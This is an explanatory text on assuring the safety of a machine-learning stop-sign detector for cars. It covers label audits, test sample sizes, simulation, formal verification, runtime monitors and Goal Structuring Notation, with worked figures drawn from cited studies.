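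High agreement doesn't show that labels are correct, because two people who follow the same bad instruction will agree on a wrong label. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method that treats such judgements as independent can give a wrong label arbitrarily high confidence. Suppose a label is as likely to be right as wrong, and each reviewer is right nine times out of ten. Three independent approvals raise the odds that the label is right to 729 to 1, but if all three reviewers share the bias that produced the label, the odds stay at 1 to 1.

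Yang and colleagues also identify conditions under which a fresh label is more informative than another check of the existing one. They tested their method on text, but the idea also applies to R-24, so the second person should start from an image without boxes. For signs in fog, the team can go further and use later images, taken when the car is closer and the sign is legible. Labellers can use the sign's position in these images to find it in the earlier ones.

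*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) explains how to choose the sample size for a label audit. If auditors check 299 randomly chosen images from a large set and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. However, a set with an error rate of only 0.2 per cent would fail this audit 45 per cent of the time. If the auditors instead check 773 images and accept up to three errors, the confidence is the same, but a set with a 0.2 per cent error rate would fail only about 7 per cent of the time.

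Klie and colleagues call this approach *acceptance sampling*. They found that deciding whether to accept a batch, without estimating its exact error rate, can require up to 50 per cent fewer checks than estimating that rate with a confidence interval. They advise sampling whole images rather than boxes, because errors in the same image may be related. Sampling boxes would also miss any sign that has no box.

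R-25 requires a separate audit of each weather condition because, if only 0.4 per cent of the images are foggy, all of them could be mislabelled without bringing the overall error rate near 1 per cent.

Software can help find label errors, but the team shouldn't use it to estimate how many there are, because Klie and colleagues warn that the images it selects are a biased sample. Penquitt and colleagues found that the best of several methods was to list a detector's reports that matched no label, starting with the most confident. On Cityscapes, this method found 44 per cent of the label errors, and 28 per cent of its alerts were real errors. A detector trained on the faulty labels would probably find fewer errors, because it would have learned some of them.

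### Including label errors in the safety argument

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to allow for label errors when working out what a test can prove. Its example is also a stop-sign detector. The probability that the detector misses a stop sign without warning the car must be at most 0.002, with 99.99 per cent confidence. If the labels are perfect and the test has 100,000 images of stop signs, the detector passes with fewer than 149 misses.

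They then allow for faulty labels. Some real failures show up in the test, and others stay hidden because the label is wrong. The hidden failures can't be more common than the faulty labels, so:

probability of a real failure ≤ probability of a failure according to the labels + probability of a faulty label

If one label in 1,000 is faulty, the faulty labels use up half of the allowed 0.002, and the detector passes only with fewer than 64 misses. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every faulty label hides a real failure, because images that are hard to label are often hard for the detector too. This assumption covers the correlated errors that make an ordinary test misleading.

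The method also shows how accurate the labels have to be. If 3 per cent of the labels are faulty, the label error rate alone is 15 times the target, and even a detector that missed nothing in the test would fail. To support a fault rate of one in 1,000 with 99.99 per cent confidence, auditors would have to check almost 9,000 of the 100,000 images and find no faults.

Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the fault rate from agreement between labellers or from repeated measurements. Relying on agreement is risky because it doesn't reveal the errors that labellers share, which are the most likely to hide a failure. The choice of test images can also conceal faults. The test uses only images with stop signs, so an image may be left out if labellers overlook its sign. Auditing the 100,000 selected images wouldn't reveal this, so the auditors also have to check images that were labelled as having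 no stop sign, starting with those taken near junctions where a map or a survey shows one.

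## Requirements on testing

With correct labels, the team can score the detector fairly, but a fair score on easy images would still be poor evidence that the car will stop. Paterson and colleagues break the argument for a test into four claims:

- The model meets the safety requirement on the test data.
- The data are good enough to test what the requirement is meant to achieve in the operating environment.
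- The testing is independent of the model's development.
- The test computer is sufficiently like the one in the car.

Independence rests mostly on keeping the verification data away from the developers. The claim about the data is harder to support, because the team has to decide which conditions to test and how many cases each one needs. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list six features that affect the images:

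| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

These levels produce the same 1,728 combinations as in the data requirements.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the detector misses a share p of the signs under one of these combinations. If the approaches to signs are independent, the probability that it finds the sign in all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a detector with an unacceptable p to have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, so it sets (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solves for n:

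n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 5 per cent, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, so the team needs 59 approaches. If the detector finds the sign in all 59, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of signs under that combination. When p is small, n is close to 3 ÷ p, and the same rule works for failures per hour.

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Testing needed, with no failures |
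|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 5% of signs under one combination | 59 approaches |
| The same for each of the 1,728 combinations | 101,952 approaches |
| Misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 in ordinary driving | 14,978 approaches, or about 300,000 miles |
| Fails less than once in 10⁸ hours | 3 × 10⁸ hours |

The 102,000 approaches support a claim much weaker than the example limit of one miss in 5,000. Road testing cannot feasibly show a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the limit for the whole car in the lane-keeping study. One car would have to drive for 34,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would need 82 years, during which nobody could retrain the model.

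A test that allows no misses rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses only one sign in 1,000 under every combination would fail about 99 of the 1,728 tests by chance. The team can allow one miss per test with the same confidence if it tests 93 approaches instead of 59, but it has to choose the rule in advance. If it tests 59 approaches, sees a miss and tries another 59, a detector that misses 5 per cent of signs has almost a 10 per cent chance of passing.

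### One approach is one case

A car records 59 frames in about two seconds, but they count as far fewer than 59 independent cases because misses tend to repeat from frame to frame. Statisticians estimate the number of independent cases equivalent to m related ones as m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two results. An approach at 80 km/h gives about 108 frames within 80 metres of the sign, which are equivalent to about two independent cases if the correlation is 0.5.

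The team should therefore count each approach once and record whether the detector found the sign early enough. Results from separate approaches can still be correlated. Fifty-nine drives past the same sign on the same foggy morning mostly show how the detector performs on that sign that morning, so the requirement should also set a minimum number of signs and days.

The result also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose one test approach in 200 is in fog, and the detector misses 4 per cent of signs in fog and none in clear air. Its overall miss rate is one in 5,000. If the manufacturer sells the car on a coast where one approach in 20 is in fog, the same detector will miss one sign in 500.

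### Separate results for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how much an overall figure can leave out. They trained a detector on BDD100K, a large set of driving images, counted how many of the people in the dataset's validation images it found, and split the results by weather and time of day.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
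| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The estimates use *subjective logic*, which separates lack of evidence from evidence for or against a claim. With r successes and s failures, belief in success is r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief is s ÷ (r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2 ÷ (r + s + 2). The estimated recall is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, here one half. For fog at dawn or dusk, belief is 5 ÷ 24 and uncertainty is 2 ÷ 24, so the estimate is 25 per cent. For trucks in fog at night, the data contained one case, which the detector missed. Simple division gives a recall of zero, while subjective logic gives 33 per cent with an uncertainty of 67 per cent, which shows more clearly that the team has almost no evidence for this case.

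Herd and colleagues report that the detector found only five of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, yet they count these conditions among those where recall looks adequate but the data are too few. If the 22 cases are independent, one can be 95 per cent confident that recall is below 42 per cent. More test data would sharpen the estimate, but the team already knows enough to improve the detector or exclude those conditions. However, several of the 22 people may have been in the same image, which would make the evidence weaker.

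Splitting the results by weather works only if the weather tags are correct. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog at dawn, the estimate for fog rose. Even a few wrong assignments visibly changed it because there were so few real cases of fog at dawn. The team should therefore audit the weather tags of its test images as well as the boxes.

Combining the results for each situation, weighted by how often that situation occurs in the data, gave the same overall recall as pooling all the results, but about 21 times as much uncertainty. To estimate risk on the road, the team would have to weight each situation by how often its cars will meet it instead. Herd and colleagues designed their method mainly for evidence gathered in use, but the calculation works equally well before release.

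Even a large test is subject to other uncertainties, and Herd and Burton propose a way to allow for them in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (2024). In an example from Fraunhofer IKS's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, a measured recall of 98 per cent falls to 96 per cent after a cautious allowance for measurement uncertainty, and to about 95 per cent when the estimate also accounts for how well the model's confidence matches its success rate. The estimated share of missed objects therefore rises from 2 to about 5 per cent. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) apply subjective logic to whole safety requirements, because it is often unclear how a metric relates to a requirement and how confident engineers can be in the result. A test requirement should therefore set a limit for the cautious estimate rather than the measured average, and state the confidence.

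### Covering pairs and choosing hard cases

As with the training data, the team can settle for covering every pair of levels instead of every combination. Rain and fog have four levels each, which makes 16 pairs, and each approach covers only one of them. The team therefore needs at least 16 × 59 = 944 approaches, which is less than 1 per cent of the original number.

The team still has to add tests for the dangerous combinations of three conditions it knows about. A balanced set of 944 approaches would contain about 26 with thick fog, darkness and a half-hidden sign, so the team would need 33 more to reach 59.

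Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a process for finding such cases. It borrows from conventional software testing the idea that a good test is one likely to reveal a defect:

1. Testers choose a measure of data quality, such as coverage of pairs of conditions, and identify the kind of defect it can reveal.
2. They measure the test set and add data if it falls short of the target.
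3. They run the model on the new data. If its performance drops, the new data contain cases that matter.
4. They repeat the process with another measure, aimed at other defects.

Sahu and Carlan tried this on a stop-sign recogniser and a model that marks railway tracks in images. The recogniser missed 3.33 per cent of stop signs in the original test images and 32.6 per cent after they added artificial snow, a condition missing from the test set. They also made small, deliberate pixel changes to images of other signs, and the recogniser classified 25.8 per cent of the altered images as stop signs.

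The railway test set covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels (99.7 per cent) but had no fog. The coverage figure couldn't reflect this gap because fog wasn't on the list of labels. Artificial fog reduced the average overlap between the marked and true regions from 57.7 to 43.9 per cent, and random sensor noise reduced it to below 5 per cent.

Both trials found real weaknesses, but a drop in performance is an unreliable measure of how good a test image is. A completely black image would score highly because any detector would fail on it. In the stop-sign trial, one set of synthetic images, made to activate unusual combinations of artificial neurons, produced a miss rate of 98.3 per cent. This may be due more to the images than to weaknesses in the detector. The stop-sign team could count a hard case only if it can occur in the ODD and people can still recognise the sign.

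Sahu and Carlan altered existing images because they lacked the resources to collect new ones, and they leave open whether synthetic test data are good enough.

### Simulation

In a simulator, the team can test situations that would be slow or dangerous to arrange, such as a sign that comes into view behind a lorry in fog. Simulation is also fast. A thousand simulators running at ten times real speed would cover 3 × 10⁸ hours in about three and a half years.

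In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) consider simulation necessary, but they say engineers must cover enough scenarios, confirm the results with some real-world testing, and be able to justify the simulation's fidelity. Their main case study, an underwater inspection robot, had so far run only in a simulated copy of their laboratory's wave tank.

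The team can check fidelity by recreating recorded approaches in the simulator and comparing the detector's results on the recorded and simulated versions. The real miss rate can't exceed the simulated miss rate plus the share of approaches in which the two results differ. If the results agree in all 299 of 299 approaches, the team can be 95 per cent confident that they differ in fewer than 1 per cent. But 1 per cent is 50 times the limit of one miss in 5,000. To show with the same confidence that the results differ in fewer than one approach in 5,000, the team would need 14,978 real approaches, as many as it would need without a simulator.

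Simulation is a poor substitute for road data when a team needs to show that the detector's miss rate is very low. It is more useful for finding failures and for testing the rest of the car. For example, the team can test whether the object database discards a sign after a few missed detections by simulating the detector's output, without realistic images.

### Proving that fog cannot change the answer

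*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a model has a stated property for every input in a defined range. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with DeepCert, a tool that combines testing with such proofs. Engineers using DeepCert describe fog as a mathematical change to an image, with strength ε. They then join this description to the neural network and look for a value of ε below which fog cannot change the class the network assigns to a test image.

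One way to prove that fog cannot change a network's answer for an image is to calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each output could take over a range of fog strengths ε. If the score for "stop sign" stays above 4 and all other scores stay below 3 for every ε from 0 to 0.3, the network will answer "stop sign" for that image at every strength in that range, including strengths that nobody has tested.

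In an illustrative plot, the detector's mean average precision falls as ε rises and drops below the required 0.90 at ε = 0.5. Paterson and colleagues reason that the detector is robust enough if fog in normal operation stays below this level. Checking this still requires matching ε = 0.5 to a real fog density. If ε is the share of a sign's colour that fog replaces, it reaches 0.5 for a sign 80 metres away when visibility is about 350 metres, and fog is often much thicker than that. The team also aimed for the detector to cope with fog as well as a highly competent human driver, which they can't establish without testing drivers.

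The proofs have other limits:

- They apply to the images in the verification set. A sign outside it has no guarantee.
- They cover only the changes in the mathematical description, which may leave out headlights reflecting off the fog.
- They need too much computing for many industrial networks. Sahu and Carlan consider such methods feasible for a few thousand neurons, while safety-critical models usually have millions.
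- A proof about the class doesn't cover the position of the box, for which Paterson and colleagues would use a separate method.

For the stop-sign team, a proof is most useful as an addition to the fog tests. It can rule out unexpected behavior between the tested fog levels, but it can't replace images of real fog.

### From a fault tree to a test result

Dong and colleagues connect hazard analysis to testing in a single method. In the HAZOP for their underwater robot, one deviation is a wrong value passed from object detection to path planning. A misclassified object can cause it, and the robot may then hit the equipment it is inspecting. They turn HAZOP entries like this one into chains of events and combine the chains in a fault tree, which gives the highest tolerable probability of misclassification. They suggest basing the target at the top of the tree on the record of human divers,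 but warn that the data may not exist.

To estimate the model's actual probability of misclassification, they divide all possible inputs into small *cells* of nearly identical inputs. The estimate is a weighted sum:

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

Here wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model is wrong about an input from that cell. The weights form the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. To estimate λᵢ, testers make many slightly altered inputs within the cell and count the errors. A model that is right about one image but wrong about most of its near-copies therefore gets a poor result, whereas an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this weakness.

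Real images have far too many cells to test. For the underwater robot, Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the weights from those, and tested the surroundings of a random sample of images. They also tried the method on a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Training the model on deliberately altered images, which is meant to make it more robust, reduced its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the model less reliable overall.

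The method needs fewer new images than plain testing, but it relies on seven assumptions. One is that the collected data match the operational profile. Dong and colleagues admit that this assumption often fails because developers balance their training data. Another is that the estimates for different cells are independent. The underlying measure also treats successive inputs as independent, although successive video frames are not.

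Labelling empty cells is a more serious problem. When no collected input falls in a cell, the method takes the model's own majority answer as correct. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records it as perfectly reliable there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and suggest paying people to label doubtful regions.

This may have affected their simplest experiment, in which a model classifies points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The method estimated an error rate of 0.489 per cent, with an upper limit of 0.490 per cent, while an ordinary test gave 1.8 per cent. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's robustness. But if the test points came from the operational profile, both figures estimate the same probability, so the upper limit of 0.490 per cent is hard to trust. A team using the method should explain any such gap before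 relying on the lower figure.

### Testing the model that will run in the car

Test results apply to the model the team tested, which may differ from the one in the car. In an example by Paterson and colleagues, developers use the software library TensorFlow, but the car's computer needs a lighter version, TensorFlow Lite, which compresses the model. Paterson and colleagues require the team to record its assumptions about hardware and software, check the real platform against them, and rerun the verification on the car's computer. These requirements also apply to every later update.

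The team should run the original and compressed models on the same images, list every sign that only one of them finds, and check whether the signs that only the original finds have something in common. Comparing overall scores is not enough, because they don't show which signs were lost. Suppose the original model finds 9,000 of 10,000 signs and the compressed one finds 8,990. The compressed model may have lost 60 signs and gained 50 others. If most of the 60 are distant signs on fast roads, hazard H1-2 has become more likely.

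Integration tests also have to cover timing. A detector that takes 50 milliseconds per image can process 20 images a second, so it can't keep up with a camera that delivers 30. If the images queue, the detections arrive later and later. If the software drops images, the rule requiring three detections in a row takes longer to satisfy. Computers may slow down when they get hot, so the team should measure the delay after an hour of driving on a hot day, with the car's other software running. Replaying stored images bypasses the camera, so the team also needs to test the complete car on some real approaches, from the first sight of the sign to a full stop at the line.

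## Requirements on monitoring in operation

Tests before release cover the roads, signs and weather that the team thought of, and all of these can change after the car is sold. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring for such changes. *Online monitoring* runs in the car, checking the ML component during driving and starting a recovery action when something is wrong, such as switching to another component or a more cautious mode. In *offline monitoring*, engineers study how the system and its surroundings have changed and check whether the hazard analysis and safety requirements still hold.

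A *runtime monitor* checks for conditions that tend to accompany the detector's errors, such as thick fog or a disagreement with the map, and triggers a safe response when it finds one. Comparing the detector's performance directly with its safety requirements would be better, but nobody labels the car's images as it drives, so the car can't count the stop signs it has missed.

### Four online monitors

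The simplest monitor checks whether the car is still inside its ODD. Engineers give each condition a measurable limit, for example a minimum visibility of 200 metres if the tests covered no thicker fog. The car estimates visibility from how quickly contrast fades with distance. If the estimate stays below the limit for two seconds, the monitor raises an alarm. To stop the car repeatedly speeding up and slowing down in patchy fog, engineers can require 30 seconds of visibility above 250 metres before the alarm ends.

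A check against the operational design domain (ODD) detects fog conditions that weren't tested long before the car reaches the next sign. It does not detect that a branch is hiding a sign on a clear day, because every measured condition is within its limits. It also misses any condition that the engineers left out of the ODD, which is why Paterson and colleagues stress that monitors need a complete description of the operating environment.

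A monitor can also measure how far an image is from the training data, without knowing what makes it unusual. Engineers run the training images through the detector and record some of the network's internal values, z₁ to zₖ. For each value, they calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. In operation, the car calculates a distance for each new image:

D² = Σ ((zᵢ − μᵢ) ÷ σᵢ)²

The engineers set the alarm limit using ordinary images that the detector was not trained on, for example so that 1 per cent of them trigger the alarm. This monitor can detect a dirty lens, or snow that nobody listed. But it would probably miss the cause of H1-1, the unlabelled signs in fog. Foggy images with unlabelled signs were in the training set, so the monitor would treat similar images as normal, and the detector has learned to ignore the signs in them. A distant stop sign is also only about 9 pixels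 wide, so even a very unusual one barely changes the values for the whole image.

Uncertainty estimates come from the detector itself. One technique, *Monte Carlo dropout*, runs the same image through the network several times, for example 20, with a different random selection of neurons switched off each time. If all 20 runs detect a stop sign, the uncertainty is low. If only 11 do, it is high. This catches blurred or half-hidden signs that the detector almost recognises, but not signs that all 20 runs miss. If each run takes 50 milliseconds and the computer does them one after another, the estimate takes one second, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 22 metres.

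Finally, the car can compare the detector's output with another source of information or a physical rule. If the map shows a stop sign and the detector reports none, one of them is wrong. A real sign must also grow in the image as the car approaches, doubling in width between 80 and 40 metres. A stop sign printed on the back of a lorry stays the same size while the car follows at a constant distance, so the rule can prevent needless braking even though the detector has recognised the sign correctly. The rule can't reveal a sign that the detector never reported, because there is no box to follow, but the map can if it includes the sign. Lidar could detect a flat plate beside the road, but thick fog weakens its laser light as well as the camera's image.

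### A full monitor requirement

In the requirements matrix, R-38 required only that the car slow down in fog thicker than in the tests. It didn't specify how often the monitor may fail or how quickly it must act. The practitioners whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed also lacked clear conditions for runtime checks. The version below uses invented figures and covers every sign missed in fog of any thickness.

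| Part | R-38 in full |
|---|---|
| Condition | The car approaches a junction in fog at up to 80 km/h, and the detector misses a stop sign that applies to it for the whole approach |
| Detection rate | The monitor raises an alarm in at least 90% of these approaches |
| False-alarm rate | It raises an alarm in at most 1% of foggy approaches to junctions where the car has right of way |
| Time to respond | The alarm comes at least 120 metres before the junction, and braking starts within 0.3 seconds |
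| Safe response | The car slows to 40 km/h at 2 metres per second squared, then stops at the line unless it has confirmed that it has right of way |

The 120 metres follow from the car's response to the alarm. At 80 km/h, the car travels about 7 metres before braking starts and 93 metres while slowing to 40 km/h. That leaves just under 21 metres, which is enough to stop by braking at 3 metres per second squared. If the alarm came at 50 metres, the car would have to brake at 5.7 metres per second squared to stop in time, and hard braking in fog is itself dangerous.

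The detector only has to find signs within 80 metres, so a check on the size or uncertainty of a sign's bounding box usually comes too late to meet R-38. The team would instead have to rely on the ODD check, the distance from the training data or the map.

### What false alarms cost

A more sensitive monitor catches more missed signs but also raises more false alarms. In the hazard log's example, the fleet makes 100,000 foggy approaches to stop signs a year, and the detector misses 1,000 of the signs. Suppose the cars also make a million foggy approaches to junctions where they have right of way. Suppose too that caught misses lead to no collisions, that one uncaught miss in 100 leads to a collision with crossing traffic, and that one false alarm in 10,000 leads to a rear-end collision.

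| Monitor setting | Misses caught | False alarms | Crossing collisions per year | Rear-end collisions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Low sensitivity | 500 (50%) | 1,000 (0.1%) | 5 | 0.1 |
| Medium sensitivity | 900 (90%) | 10,000 (1%) | 1 | 1 |
| High sensitivity | 990 (99%) | 100,000 (10%) | 0.1 | 10 |

The medium setting, which R-38 uses, results in the fewest collisions. The high setting nearly eliminates crossing collisions but causes about as many rear-end collisions as it prevents. Rear-end collisions may be less severe, so a team that weighted collisions by severity might accept more false alarms. The team would still have to record needless slowing in the hazard log as a consequence of its monitor.

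Even at the medium setting, 10,000 of the 10,900 alarms (92 per cent) are false, because missed signs are rare. A supervising driver may learn to override the alarms with the accelerator, and would then also override some of the correct ones.

### When the monitor and the detector fail together

The 90 per cent in R-38 applies to signs that the detector has missed. A monitor's performance on all signs can be a very poor guide to its performance on these. Suppose the team uses a second detector as the monitor, and each detector misses one sign in 100. If the two fail independently, the monitor catches 990 of the first detector's 1,000 misses. But if the team trained both on the same badly labelled images, they may both miss 600 of the same signs. The monitor then catches only 400 of the 1,000, or 40 per cent, although it still finds 99 per cent of all signs.

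Testers therefore have to collect the detector's misses and run the monitor on them. If the monitor catches all of 29 independent misses, they can be 95 per cent confident that its detection rate is above 90 per cent. If the detector misses once in 100 foggy approaches, they need about 2,900 such approaches to collect 29 misses. The test is strict, since a monitor that catches 95 per cent of misses would pass it only 23 per cent of the time. Reusing the misses that the team used to set the alarm limit would take less testing, but it would overstate the monitor's detection rate.

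### A confidence score for automated parking

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive a monitor from a hazard analysis. Their example is automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off area to a free space. The method has five steps:

1. Engineers list what the car must be able to do, such as detect an obstacle, and the conditions that each ability depends on.
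2. For each hazard, they trace the events that lead to it and follow from it, and build a fault tree.
3. They give the relevant conditions measurable limits. Fog, for example, has five levels, and the thickest has a visibility below 60 metres.
4. They convert the fault tree into a *Bayesian network*, in which each event's probability depends on the events that cause it. Experts estimate the initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine them.
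5. In operation, the car enters the current weather, lighting and speed, and the network calculates a confidence score.

The score also accounts for how complete the training data are and for the model's uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout. The hazard analysis adds conditions that the detector's uncertainty wouldn't reflect, such as a wet road, which makes the car slower to stop but may not make a pedestrian harder to see.

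Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in a driving simulator, with a script that changed the weather during the drive. The demonstration shows that a car can calculate the score as it drives. However, they report no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear whether the score falls when the detector is about to miss someone. To meet a requirement like R-38, engineers would also have to choose the score at which the car responds.

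A decision tree refined the ODD limits using rules learned from simulated drives. Some of the published rules contradict each other. A car at 60 km/h in dry weather can match one rule that places it outside the ODD and another that places it inside. Under another pair of rules, heavy rain at high speed is inside the ODD when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres but outside it when visibility is better. This reading assumes that the fog value means visibility in metres, as it does in the published table of limits. Engineers should therefore review learned limits before a monitor uses them.

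### Estimating performance from cars on the road

CUBICS, the method by Herd and colleagues that estimates performance separately for each situation, can also use data from cars in operation. A manufacturer can run a detector in *shadow mode*, in which it processes real images but does not influence the car. Each success or failure then updates the estimate for the situation in which it occurred, but a miss can be counted only if other evidence, such as the map or the driver braking, reveals it.

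The car's estimate of which situation it is in may be uncertain. If it gives fog a probability of 80 per cent and clear air 20 per cent, CUBICS counts a missed sign as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in clear air. In a simulation with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, the estimated failure rates approached the true ones over 5,000 cycles, and the estimates for rare combinations remained more uncertain. But the true situation was always known in the simulation, so it didn't test how well this splitting works.

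Splitting the evidence from each approach between weather conditions according to their estimated probabilities could make estimates for rare conditions inaccurate. Suppose one approach in 200 is in fog, and the detector misses 10 per cent of signs in fog and 0.1 per cent in clear air. The car's weather software assigns a 99 per cent probability of fog to foggy approaches and 1 per cent to clear ones. Clear approaches are so common that they contribute about twice as much evidence to the fog estimate as foggy ones do. The estimated miss rate in fog is then 3.4 per cent, about a third of the true rate.

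Herd and colleagues acknowledge that CUBICS gives old and new evidence equal weight, so it can be slow to reflect drift, such as a gradual decline in performance as lenses age. If a detector misses 1 per cent of signs in its first 100,000 approaches and 5 per cent in the next 10,000, the combined estimate is only 1.4 per cent. The team should therefore also calculate the rate for recent approaches alone. CUBICS can't reveal failures in situations that nobody has defined. Herd and colleagues leave connecting it to runtime monitors for future work.

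Some drift can be detected without knowing the right answers. For medical systems, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends tracking changes in inputs and outputs, and how often doctors override the algorithm. A car manufacturer could similarly track driver interventions and the number of stop signs its cars report. If cars that usually report 50 signs per 1,000 miles start to report 40 on the same roads, something is wrong. But a rise in the miss rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent would lower the count by only about half a sign, which a small change in routes could hide.

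### A prostate-cancer system in hospitals

The Paige Prostate Suite examines digital images of prostate tissue, marks areas that may be cancerous and grades the cancer. A pathologist makes the final diagnosis. Paterson and colleagues cite it as a system whose use in hospitals revealed hazardous conditions that had been missed during design. In their example, the system correctly classifies a slide as suspicious but marks only part of the tumour on its map of the tissue.

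In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) documented how hospitals use the system and applied guide words such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect" to its outputs. They identified eight hazards and compared them with the analysis from development. They describe the incomplete map as a more refined definition of a hazard and rate its risk as minor. They found it by analysing the workflow, which a hospital can do before anyone is harmed.

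The analysis also shows how local conditions can cause hazards. One hospital did not allow the system direct access to patients' identities, so the hospital's software removes the identities before sending the images and matches the results to the patients afterwards. If it matches them wrongly, a patient with cancer could appear to have a clear result even though the model made no error. To prevent this, the hospital's records system creates a separate link to the results for each patient. The developers could not have tested this arrangement fully in advance, because it differs from hospital to hospital.

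The same project collected data on disagreements between doctors and the system, which Browning, Colling and colleagues report in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. In two phases of the study, pathologists completed and locked their own report before they saw the system's output, and the team recorded and resolved any disagreements. Seeing the output changed the diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients (5.4 per cent), and five of the changes could have affected treatment.

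Because the pathologists decided first, each disagreement with the system was a warning that one side might be wrong. A tumour that both the pathologist and the system missed would produce no disagreement. When pathologists could see the system's output while they worked, average turnaround was 30.1 hours shorter than without the system, but their judgement was no longer an independent check on it.

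### From a field event back to the hazard log

Suppose drivers of the stop-sign car report that it sometimes queues at a junction and then drives through without stopping at the line. The recordings show that the detector found the sign every time. The object database discarded it while the car was queuing, because R-42 requires the database to keep a sign only "until the car has stopped or left". The hazard analysis had said "stopped for it", but R-42 omits "for it".

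None of the monitors on the detector would have raised an alarm, because the detector was right. The database also met its requirement. The administrator therefore reopens H1-3 and adds the recordings as evidence. The software lead corrects R-42 and adds a test with a queue. Nobody needs to retrain the detector, but the safety lead must check whether other requirements lost part of their meaning in the same way.

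A different event does lead to retraining. Suppose some towns install stop signs with flickering lights, and the detector misses half of them. If one approach in 10,000 is to such a sign, the fleet makes 2,000 of these approaches a year and runs 1,000 signs, as many as in fog. The new cause therefore gets the same initial rating as H1-1, an intolerable 20. The team then works through the following steps:

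1. It limits the immediate risk by switching off the automated function near the affected junctions.
2. It adds the cause to the log as H1-4 and marks which claims in the safety argument the event has called into doubt.
3. It adds flickering signs to the requirements on data, labelling and testing, and checks whether the ODD description should mention them.
4. It collects images in several towns and assigns whole locations to either training or testing.
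5. It retrains and compresses the detector, then repeats all the safety tests, including those in fog and clear weather.
6. It recalibrates and retests the monitors.
7. It runs the new detector in shadow mode at the affected junctions before switching the function back on.

A team could easily overlook the sixth step. Retraining changes the network's internal values, so the old means, standard deviations and alarm limit no longer fit. The retrained detector may also miss different signs from the old one, so a monitor that caught 90 per cent of the old detector's misses may catch far fewer of the new one's.

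## How the safety argument is built in Goal Structuring Notation

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), engineers draw the safety argument as a diagram. Each claim has its own box, with arrows to the smaller claims and evidence that support it. When stop signs with flickering lights appear on the roads, for example, the team has to work out which of its claims still hold. This is harder if the argument runs through hundreds of pages of prose, because two readers may disagree about what the claims are and which test supports each one.

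### The notation

GSN has six main elements:

| Element | Shape | Content | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that is either true or false | The detector misses fewer than 1% of stop signs in fog |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way engineers divide a claim into smaller ones | Argue over each weather condition in the ODD |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Fog test of model version 4.2 |
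| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that fixes what a claim means | The ODD description |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement the argument relies on without supporting it | The map is less than a month old |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The reason for a claim or strategy | Drivers also find fog the hardest condition |

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements of the argument. "Supported by" has a solid head and leads from a claim down to a strategy, smaller claims or evidence. "In context of" has a hollow head and leads to a context, assumption or justification.

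A diamond under a claim means that it is *undeveloped*, so engineers have worded it but not yet supported it. A small triangle means that it is *uninstantiated*, so its wording still contains a blank in curly brackets, such as "{ML component}", that engineers have to fill in. In a reusable pattern, other symbols show where engineers must repeat a branch or choose between branches. An *assurance claim point*, a small square on an arrow, marks a link that needs its own argument for why readers should trust it.

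Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the 1990s. In his 1998 doctoral thesis there, Tim Kelly worked out how to divide claims systematically and reuse the resulting structures. The Assurance Case Working Group now maintains GSN as a community standard, which reached version 2 in 2018 and version 3 in 2021.

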